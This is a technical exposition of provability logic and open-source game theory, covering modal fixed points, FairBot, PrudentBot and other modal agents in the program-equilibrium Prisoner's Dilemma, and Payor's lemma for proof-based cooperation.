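The simplest case is ⊠⊠v, whose fixed point is ⊠⊤. Let a = ⊠⊤, b = ⊠a and c = ⊠b. Then c = ⊠⊠a, so we have to show that c = a. By conditions 1 and 5, ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠x for every x, so a ≤ b and a ≤ c. Applying ⊠ to a ≤ b reverses the order and gives c ≤ b. By condition 4, c ≤ □c, and since c ≤ b, it follows that c ≤ □b. Since c = ⊠b, condition 3 then gives c ≤ ⊠⊤ = a. Together with a ≤ c, this proves c = a.

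These fixed points need not be unique. In a structure with only ⊥ and ⊤, where □ changes nothing and ⊠ swaps the two, □ behaves like "is true" and ⊠ like "is false". In this structure, every term with an even number of ⊠'s has both elements as fixed points, like the truth-teller, and every term with an odd number has none, like the liar. For terms with four ⊠'s, Kumasaka and Kurahashi found fixed points in some cases and conjecture that others can lack them.

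**The hierarchy.** For terms with one ⊠, it is enough to consider ⊠v, ⊠□v, ⊠□²v and so on, because moving symbols from the front of a term to the back does not affect whether it has a fixed point. If one term in this list has a fixed point, so do all the later ones, but none of these implications reverses. For the first step, a structure with five elements is enough. Let ⊥ be the least element and ⊤ the greatest, with b₀ below both b₁ and c, and let the operators be:

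| x | ⊥ | b₀ | b₁ | c | ⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □x | ⊥ | b₁ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| ⊠x | ⊤ | c | b₀ | b₀ | b₀ |

No element b satisfies ⊠b = b, so ⊠v has no fixed point. But □b₀ = b₁ and ⊠b₁ = b₀, so b₀ is a fixed point of ⊠□v.

A Gödelian fixed point is an element a with a = ⊠a. For example, the negation of the Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own refutability. If a structure has such an element, that element must be ⊠⊤, and every term that contains ⊠ then has exactly one fixed point. An abstract second incompleteness theorem also follows: if the structure is consistent, ⊠⊤ is not refutable. At the top of the hierarchy, a single Gödelian fixed point therefore recovers much of what GL provides.

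**Löb's theorem without fixed points.** To express Löb's theorem we need conjunction. In a structure with conjunction, it becomes the rule that if x ∧ ⊠x ≤ ⊥, then x ≤ ⊥. (If we read x as ¬A, this is the rule that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.) Kumasaka and Kurahashi also strengthen condition 3 to an analogue of distribution:

If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠(y ∧ z), then x ≤ ⊠z.

Under this condition, every term with an even number of ⊠'s has a fixed point, and a term with an odd number has one exactly when a Gödelian fixed point exists. If for every x there is also an element p with p = ⊠(p ∧ x), Löb's theorem follows.

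The converse fails. Take three elements, ⊥ < a < ⊤, let □ be the identity, and let ⊠⊥ = ⊤, ⊠a = ⊤ and ⊠⊤ = a. This structure satisfies all the conditions, including the stronger one. It also satisfies Löb's theorem, because x ∧ ⊠x is a when x is a or ⊤, so only ⊥ meets the rule's assumption. But ⊠ has no fixed point, and neither does any other term with an odd number of ⊠'s. In GL we could derive fixed points because Löb's axiom is an implication that we can use inside other formulas. These structures have no implication, and the rule alone is too weak to guarantee fixed points.

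### Existence and uniqueness compared

In the modal logics below, fixed points exist if every modalized equation has a solution without self-reference. For Rosser's predicate and normalized proofs, they exist if some sentence of arithmetic solves the equation.

| Setting | Existence | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| GL | yes | yes |
| K4 | no; p ↔ ¬□p has no solution | no |
| Sacchetti's logics | yes | yes |
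| Interpretability logic IL | yes | yes |
| Intuitionistic GL | yes | yes |
| Bimodal CS, CSM and ER | yes | yes |
| Infinitary GL | yes, if p lies under finitely many boxed formulas | yes |
| Quantified GL | no, though PA has self-referential solutions | yes |
| Rosser's predicate | yes | depends on the equation and the predicate |
| Normalized proofs | yes | the proof from GL fails |
| Abstract structures in general | yes for terms with no ⊠ or two; not for all terms with an odd number | no |
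| Abstract structures with a Gödelian fixed point | yes | yes for terms that contain ⊠ |

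## How do programs that quote themselves play against each other?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
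| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. In a game played only once, each player therefore does best by defecting, so they get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if they both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs for which neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but in other equilibria both cooperate.

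### Three ways to use source code

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can get its own source code for the comparison by quining. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opposing CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

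Tennenholtz used this kind of comparison to prove a much more general result. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), program equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff an opponent could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1.

Cooperation between CliqueBots is fragile. Adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

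A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev introduced, looks for a proof. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. FairBot also needs quining, because the sentence it tries to prove mentions FairBot.

JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It doesn't need quining, because its code can contain a copy of FairBot's code, which is already complete.

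Barasz and colleagues represent all these agents as arithmetical formulas with one free variable. We write X(Y) for the sentence that results from putting the name of Y's Gödel number into the formula X. If X(Y) is true, X cooperates with Y, and if it is false, X defects. Let app(z, x) be the Gödel number of the sentence that results from putting the name of x into the formula with number z. Then PA proves:

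- CliqueBot(z) ↔ z = ⌜CliqueBot⌝
- FairBot(z) ↔ Prov(app(z, ⌜FairBot⌝))
- JustBot(z) ↔ Prov(app(z, ⌜FairBot⌝))

The first two definitions use the diagonal lemma with an extra variable. For CliqueBot, φ(x, z) is z = x, and for FairBot it is Prov(app(z, x)). For programs, Kleene's recursion theorem provides the same kind of self-reference. JustBot's definition needs no self-reference, since ⌜FairBot⌝ is already a fixed number. Quining is also unnecessary if the game gives each program its own source code, as Oesterheld assumes.

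No computer can decide in general whether PA proves a sentence, so we could not run FairBot in this form. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agents can consult an oracle that answers such questions. A version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length can run on a computer, and it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

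### FairBot against FairBot

Suppose two players have written FairBot in different ways. Let p be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and q the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves

- p ↔ □q
- q ↔ □p

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why this looks like an infinite regress, because each program waits to prove something about the other, which is also waiting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible. But substituting □p for q gives p ↔ □□p, whose fixed point is ⊤. PA therefore proves p, and likewise q, so both programs cooperate.

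Löb's theorem also shows directly that both programs cooperate. If PA proves p ∧ q, it proves both p and q, so each program cooperates. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q. In the rank table, both programs cooperate at rank 0 because every boxed formula is true there. They cooperate at each later rank because they cooperated at all the lower ones.

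The box is essential because equations without it can have several solutions or none. FairBot avoids this because its action depends on whether the opponent's cooperation is provable. If two programs instead copied each other's actions, their equations would be p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one copied its opponent and the other did the opposite, the equations would be p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which have no solution. Barasz and colleagues mention earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge on strategies that depend on the opponent's output, which often have the same problem.

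The result also depends on which action the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots satisfy p ↔ ¬□¬q and q ↔ ¬□¬p. These are FairBot's equations with cooperation and defection exchanged, so PA proves that both defect. CupodBot therefore does worse against itself than FairBot does, even though it cooperates by default. When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot's action satisfies p ↔ □¬□¬p, whose solution is □⊥, and CupodBot's action is equivalent to ¬□⊥. FairBot therefore defects while CupodBot cooperates.

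An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and everything PA proves is true. If an unexploitable agent cooperates with itself, two copies of it form a program equilibrium. Each copy gets 3, and a player could get more only by defecting against an opponent that cooperates, which is impossible against an unexploitable agent.

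Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the false axiom □⊥. Their equations are p ↔ □(¬□⊥ → q) and q ↔ □(□⊥ → p), and p and q are again both true at every rank. But the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. If its opponent cooperates exactly when □⊥ holds, it proves that the opponent cooperates, although the opponent defects.

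### Modal agents

FairBot is a modal agent, one of a large class of agents that we can study with GL. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it and against simpler modal agents.

**Definition.** X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a formula φ, modalized in all its letters, such that for every agent Z

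PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent acts against it. An agent of rank 1 can also consider how its opponent acts against agents of rank 0, and so on. An agent's rank is unrelated to the rank of a world in a Kripke model. It also differs from the agent's number of nested boxes, although Arbital's *Modal combat* describes rank that way too. An agent with the formula □□Z(X) has two nested boxes but rank 0.

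Here are the modal agents we need, including two that always take the same action:

| Agent X | X(Z) is equivalent to | Rank of agent |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □Z(FairBot) | 0 |
| JustBot | □Z(FairBot) | 1 |
| TrollBot | □Z(DefectBot) | 1 |
| PrudentBot | □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)) | 1 |

As we saw, an agent's definition may also mention the agent's own action, since we can always rewrite the definition without that mention. For example, Oesterheld describes CIMCIC, an agent by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates (p) if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's (q). This implication is a weaker statement than q itself, but the equation p ↔ □(p → q) has the solution □q, so with unlimited proof search CIMCIC follows the same rule as FairBot.

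#### From a match to a pair of equations

Suppose modal agents X and Y play each other. Let p be X(Y) and q be Y(X). If X uses the simpler agents X₁, …, Xₘ and Y uses Y₁, …, Yₙ, the definitions give

- p ↔ φ_X(q, Y(X₁), …, Y(Xₘ))
- q ↔ φ_Y(p, X(Y₁), …, X(Yₙ))

The other sentences in these equations come from matches in which one agent has a lower rank, and we solve those matches first. Each time we replace an agent with one of lower rank, the sum of the two agents' ranks goes down, so the process ends. Once we have letterless sentences for those matches, only p and q are unknown, and both equations are modalized. By the simultaneous fixed-point theorem, the equations have a unique solution, H for p and I for q.

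The arithmetical sentences X(Y) and Y(X) also solve these equations, by the definition of the agents. Since solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, PA proves X(Y) ↔ H and Y(X) ↔ I. The outcome therefore depends only on the agents' modal formulas, not on the programming language, the coding of sentences as numbers or how each agent got access to its own code. The truth values of the letterless sentences H and I stop changing at high enough ranks, so a rank table gives both actions. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that computes these outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns formalized modal agents in Lean in 2026.

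The restriction to lower ranks stops the definitions from going on forever. *Infinite modal combat* considers agents without this restriction. Some of them, called ProcrastinationBots, still cooperate with each other, but the analysis fails in the most general case.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted an unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. They found one, PrudentBot, only after they had written their program for computing outcomes. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

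PrudentBot cooperates with Z if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that Z cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The second makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everything. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it, so PrudentBot's definition expresses the second condition as □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

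DefectBot's actions are all equivalent to ⊥, so when PrudentBot plays against it, PrudentBot's first condition becomes □⊥ and its second becomes □⊤. PrudentBot's action is therefore equivalent to □⊥, which is false, so PrudentBot defects.

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition is □⊤, which is true. The second is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This sentence is true only at ranks 0 and 1, so PrudentBot defects. PA+2 can prove that it defects, but PA and PA+1 cannot.

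When PrudentBot plays FairBot, its second condition is □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), because FairBot's action against DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥. This condition is provable, so the equations reduce to p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, where p is PrudentBot's action and q is FairBot's. These are the same equations as in the match between two FairBots, so both agents cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays against itself, the second condition holds for the same reason, since PrudentBot's action against DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥. The equation becomes p ↔ □p, so both copies cooperate.

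The next table gives the row agent's action against the column agent. A sentence with one or more boxes in front of ⊥ is false, so the row agent cooperates only where the entry is ⊤.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| FairBot | ⊤ | □⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| PrudentBot | □□⊥ | □⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and one might object that this treats a trusting opponent badly. Barasz and colleagues reply that people already behave this way towards many things that don't predict their actions. For example, a cold virus could mutate into a more dangerous form but usually doesn't, which makes it a CooperateBot in a suitable Prisoner's Dilemma. People still don't feel obliged to cooperate with it by infecting their friends. If we cared about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs would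 be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

#### Why the second check needs PA+1

Suppose we change PrudentBot so that it uses PA for both conditions. Its formula is then □Z(X) ∧ □¬Z(DefectBot). Against FairBot, the second condition becomes □¬□⊥, since FairBot's action against DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥. To satisfy it, PA would have to prove its own consistency. With p for the changed agent's action and q for FairBot's, the table is:

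| Rank | □q | □¬□⊥ | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 or higher | false | false | false | false |

So p is equivalent to □⊥ and q to □□⊥, and both agents defect. The changed agent also defects against itself, because its action against DefectBot is again □⊥.

Oesterheld gives an intuitive explanation. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so an agent such as FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates and would cooperate with it. Any proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore has to assume that PA is consistent, as PA+1 does.

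The same reasoning shows which versions of PrudentBot cooperate with each other. Suppose a version uses PA+m for its first condition and PA+n for its second. It cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ holds, so proving that it defects against DefectBot requires PA+(m+1) or a stronger theory. Two versions cooperate exactly when each one's second theory proves the consistency of the other's first theory. For example, the original PrudentBot does not cooperate with a version that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. A version that uses PA and PA+100 would cooperate with both.

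#### Is PrudentBot always better than FairBot?

According to Arbital, PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, but this is not true against every opponent. A forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, asked whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself must be equivalent to FairBot. A commenter gave a counterexample, which we can call DoubleBot:

DoubleBot(Z) ↔ □□Z(DoubleBot).

DoubleBot cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates with itself, and it is unexploitable because PA proves only truths. It also cooperates with FairBot, because their equations, p ↔ □q and q ↔ □□p, make both p and q true at every rank. But DoubleBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ is true. PA+1 doesn't prove that □□⊥ is false, so it doesn't prove that DoubleBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against DoubleBot, and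 DoubleBot also defects.

Against DoubleBot, FairBot therefore gets 3 and PrudentBot gets only 1. PrudentBot would cooperate with DoubleBot if its second condition used PA+2. As Barasz and colleagues note, a stronger theory in the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. But for any n, a PrudentBot that uses PA+n still fails to cooperate with an agent that has n + 1 boxes where DoubleBot has two.

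The commenter also showed that there is no counterexample without nested boxes. The only such agents of rank 0 that are unexploitable are those with formulas equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ or □q, where q is the opponent's action. Of these, only FairBot, whose formula is □q, cooperates with itself.

### Why modal agents respond only to behaviour

Two agents Y and Y′ are behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent Z, PA proves Y(Z) ↔ Y′(Z). Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent always treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike.

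*Proof.* Let X be a modal agent with the formula φ and the simpler agents X₁, …, Xₙ. Then PA proves

- X(Y) ↔ φ(Y(X), Y(X₁), …, Y(Xₙ))
- X(Y′) ↔ φ(Y′(X), Y′(X₁), …, Y′(Xₙ))

By assumption, PA proves that each sentence inside the first φ is equivalent to the corresponding one inside the second. By necessitation it also proves that these equivalences are provable, so the substitution lemma lets us replace them inside boxes. Hence PA proves X(Y) ↔ X(Y′). ∎

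CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. Let CliqueBot′ be the formula CliqueBot(z) ∧ 0 = 0. It is logically equivalent to CliqueBot, so the two agents act alike against every opponent. But their Gödel numbers differ, so CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against CliqueBot′.

CliqueBot′ still contains the original CliqueBot's number and cooperates only with the original. A second CliqueBot constructed from scratch, with a different coding or diagonal construction, cooperates only with itself. The two CliqueBots satisfy the same definition but are not behaviourally equivalent. The choice of fixed point therefore matters for CliqueBot, but it makes no difference when FairBot plays any modal agent, because the modal equations have unique solutions.

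### What agents of rank 0 cannot do

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it considers how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues showed that some reference to a third agent is unavoidable.

**Theorem.** No modal agent of rank 0 achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

*Proof.* Let X have the formula φ(q), where q is its opponent's action against X. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves X(FairBot). By necessitation, PA also proves □X(FairBot), which is equivalent to FairBot(X). So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. Replacing q with either action therefore gives a sentence equivalent to φ(⊤). Since PA proves X(FairBot), it also proves X(CooperateBot), and X cooperates with CooperateBot. ∎

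The theorem requires the cooperation to be mutual, which excludes the agent of rank 0 with the formula ¬□q. This agent defects against CooperateBot, because ¬□⊤ is false. Against FairBot, its equation is p ↔ ¬□□p, whose solution ¬□□⊥ is true, so it cooperates. But PA doesn't prove ¬□□⊥, so FairBot defects and exploits the agent.

### Obstacles to an optimal agent

No agent is optimal in the sense of doing at least as well as every other agent against every opponent, because for any agent X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. This opponent recognizes X by its source code, which a modal agent cannot do. The argument therefore does not rule out that an agent such as PrudentBot is optimal among modal agents, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to this.

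**TrollBot** cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot's action against DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, so TrollBot's action against PrudentBot is equivalent to □□⊥. TrollBot therefore defects against PrudentBot, even though PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot is sensible. TrollBot also defects against itself, a case Arbital leaves as an exercise, because its action is again equivalent to □□⊥. In general, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, we can construct another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no agent can be best against all such opponents.

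We might respond by judging an agent only on whether it makes the right choice in each match, ignoring rewards and punishments for its choices elsewhere. The other two obstacles still apply.

**JustBot** has the same formula as FairBot, □Z(FairBot), and is behaviourally equivalent to it. But an agent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot. PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, and the agent defects and gets 4. The best policy is therefore to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, or exploit JustBot at all, because modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike.

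**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number K:

WaitFairBot_K(Z) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Z(WaitFairBot_K)).

The second part means that PA+K proves that Z cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. The first part is true of the natural numbers, so WaitFairBot_K cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA+K proves will cooperate with it. But the first part is false at ranks 0 to K, so at these ranks WaitFairBot_K defects against every opponent, as DefectBot does.

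Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length, but rank tables give a short one. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. The sentence X(DefectBot) is then false at every rank from some n upwards. Choose K ≥ n. X's action at a given rank depends only on its opponent's actions at lower ranks, and WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at ranks 0 to K. So at these ranks, X acts against WaitFairBot_K as it does against DefectBot, and in particular it defects at rank K. At every higher rank, the second part of WaitFairBot_K's formula is false, because ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true at rank K while X's cooperation is false there. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects against X at every rank. ∎

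CooperateBot achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for every K, but DefectBot exploits CooperateBot. A modal agent can check only a finite number of ranks, so it can't tell some WaitFairBots from DefectBot.

These obstacles do not rule out every useful definition of optimality, and Barasz and colleagues list the question as an open problem. They suggest that agents with quantifiers, which could check whether an opponent is unexploitable, might avoid some of the obstacles. They also consider PrudentBot good enough in practice, since nobody trying to win would submit TrollBot or JustBot. But a later commenter on Arbital's page thought there was probably no deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents, and had turned to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to sentences not yet proved or disproved.

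### Matching pennies

Modal agents also do badly in some games where each player has to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Mennen (2017) considered a version of modal combat in which each player submits a deterministic modal agent but may choose that agent at random. This version has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them could do better by switching to another.

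The proof first shows that for any finite set of modal agents for one player, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all. PerseveranceBot makes the choice at each rank that would have beaten its opponent's choice one rank lower. A modal agent's choice stops changing at high enough ranks, whatever its opponent does, for the same reason that fixed points do. PerseveranceBot therefore beats any given modal agent from some rank onwards.

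PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, since its choice may never stop changing as the rank increases. But for any finite set of opponents, there is a rank N from which all their choices against PerseveranceBot stay the same. We can change PerseveranceBot so that it follows the same rule up to rank N + 1 and repeats its last choice at every higher rank. A modal formula can describe this behaviour because it only has to pick out finitely many ranks. For example, □(□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ → h), where h means that the opponent chooses heads, is true at ranks above n exactly when the opponent chooses heads at rank n. The modified PerseveranceBot is a modal agent that beats every agent in the set.

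Suppose player 1 chooses a modal agent at random, using any probability distribution. There are only countably many modal agents, so some finite set contains player 1's choice with more than 99% probability. Player 2 can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set, and so wins more than 99% of the time. Player 1 can do the same against any random choice by player 2. In a Nash equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win at least 99% of the time, which is impossible.

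Mennen proved that players who choose their modal agents randomly and independently can still produce any joint probability distribution over their actions. Player 1's possible agents can act differently against certain test agents, and the other players' agents can work out which actions to take by proving how Player 1's agent acts against those test agents. In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the players do best if exactly one of them cooperates, they can use this method to choose the cooperator at random.

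Mennen also allowed the modal agents themselves to randomize. Every game with finitely many players and actions, including matching pennies, then has an equilibrium, because each player can simply submit an agent that ignores the others' source code and plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game. Mennen left open whether there is always an equilibrium for which no other choice of agents would make every player better off.

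## Can agents cooperate without Löb's theorem?

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, whose proof uses an extra self-referential sentence. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell write that sentence as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". James Payor found a lemma that can be used to prove cooperation without that extra sentence, and Critch published it in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

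### Payor's lemma

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Proof.* PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), by line 1, necessitation and distribution
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption
4. □x → x, by lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), by line 4 and necessitation
6. x, by lines 3 and 5 ∎

The proof doesn't use Löb's axiom or □A → □□A, so it works even in the basic modal logic K. Kripke models give another short proof. Suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every world of a model, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false. But □x is true at v, which is a contradiction. This argument works for any relation between worlds, including one where a world sees itself.

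Löb's theorem instead assumes □x → x. Line 4 shows that Payor's assumption implies Löb's. The two are equivalent in GL, which proves □x ↔ □(□x → x), but Payor's assumption can be strictly stronger outside GL. For example, at a world that sees only itself and where x is false, □x → x is true but □(□x → x) → x is false. So Payor's lemma is easier to prove partly because it assumes more.

### Cooperation in a group

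Critch applied the lemma to three agents. Let the sentences A, B and C mean that the first, second and third agents cooperate, respectively, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent may search for proofs in its own extension of PA. We write □_A X for "the first agent's theory proves X", and □_E X for □_A X ∧ □_B X ∧ □_C X.

**Theorem.** Suppose PA proves

- □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- □_C(□_E E → E) → C

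Then PA proves E, so all three agents cooperate.

*Proof.* Together the three conditions give □_E(□_E E → E) → E. The operator □_E obeys necessitation and distribution because □_A, □_B and □_C do. Payor's lemma, with □_E as the box, gives E. ∎

Critch reads □_E E → E as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does cooperate. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. If each of the three theories adds only finitely many axioms to PA, □_E is also provability in a single theory, PA plus the axiom α ∨ β ∨ γ, where α, β and γ are the conjunctions of the axioms that the respective theories add.

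Each agent's definition mentions E, which mentions all three agents, so we still need quining, or the diagonal lemma for several sentences, to construct them. Payor's lemma only removes the need for a further self-referential sentence in the proof.

Critch estimates that this route to cooperation takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a route that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The ratio depends on what we count. For example, our proof of Löb's theorem had eleven lines, one of which relied on the diagonal lemma.

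In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor (2023) gave several related designs. The simplest has two agents with

- □(□A → B) → A
- □A → B

The second agent's condition, □A → B, is what the first agent tries to prove. Necessitation gives □(□A → B), so A holds. Applying necessitation to A gives □A, so B holds.

In another design, each of three agents asks what the others would do if its own cooperation were provable:

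- □(□A → B ∧ C) → A
- □(□B → A ∧ C) → B
- □(□C → A ∧ B) → C

Payor's proof removes one agent at a time. If B and C are both provable, the first condition gives A, so PA proves □B ∧ □C → A. By necessitation and distribution, □□C → □(□B → A). Since □C implies □□C, □C also implies □(□B → A ∧ C) and hence B. By symmetry, □C implies A. So PA proves □C → A ∧ B, and the third condition gives C. Then □C holds, and A and B follow. Unlike Critch's proof, this one needs □C → □□C.

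Payor also considered a shared leader X, with X ↔ □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C), whom everyone follows if □X holds. The logic is then very short, but Payor warned that the group can be manipulated if the leader's checks are unreliable.

### The Payorian FairBot

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post of March 2026, turns the lemma into a rule for a single agent. Let A mean that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does. The Payorian FairBot satisfies

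A ↔ □(□A → B).

It cooperates if PA proves that its own provable cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. Two Payorian FairBots cooperate, by a proof that needs no lemma at all:

1. □B → □(□A → B), because B implies □A → B
2. □B → A, by the definition of A
3. □(□B → A), by necessitation
4. B, by the definition of B
5. A, by line 4, necessitation and line 2

This rule is equivalent to that of the ordinary FairBot, A ↔ □B, though it looks different. The equation p ↔ □(□p → q) is modalized and its right side begins with a box, so we can solve it by putting ⊤ for p on the right side. The solution is □(□⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q. By uniqueness, PA proves A ↔ □B. The Payorian FairBot therefore takes the same action as FairBot against every modal agent, including DefectBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot. "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", a July 2026 follow-up to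 the March post, seems, from its title, to reach the same conclusion.

We can prove this equivalence directly in K4, which has the axiom □X → □□X but not Löb's axiom. Since A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, A implies □A and therefore □□A. A also implies □(□A → B), so □B follows by distribution. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A.

In K4, however, the existence of a Payorian FairBot is a strong assumption. Since A is equivalent to □B, its definition becomes □B ↔ □(□□B → B). Now suppose □(□B → B). Then □□(□B → B), so □(□□B → □B), and hence □(□□B → B). By the equivalence, □B follows. This proves Löb's axiom for B, so K4 plus the assumption that a Payorian FairBot exists against every opponent implies Löb's axiom in general.

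Payor saw a similar connection, writing that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". To show this, he proved Löb's theorem using the same kind of sentence. Suppose PA proves □S → S, and let X ↔ □(X → S). Then X implies □X, so by distribution X implies □S, and therefore S. Since PA proves X → S, by necessitation it also proves □(X → S), which is equivalent to X, so it proves S. Payor had hoped the constructions would cover cases that Löb's theorem doesn't, but he was unsure whether they do.

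### Are the Kripke proofs easier?

The March post recommends the Payorian rule because of how the proof of cooperation looks in a Kripke model. Suppose two Payorian FairBots play each other and A is false at a world w₀. Then w₀ sees a world w₁ where □A is true and B is false. By the definition of B, w₁ sees a world w₂ where □B is true and A is false. But □A is true at w₁, so A must be true at w₂, which is a contradiction.

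Assuming there is a proof that the agent cooperates, the post interprets w₁ as the agent's simulation of its opponent and w₂ as the simulated opponent's simulation of the agent. The regress stops there because □A already settles what the agent does at w₂. In an earlier attempt to prove that two ordinary FairBots cooperate, the author added the Löb sentence to the model by hand and had to go four worlds deep to find a contradiction.

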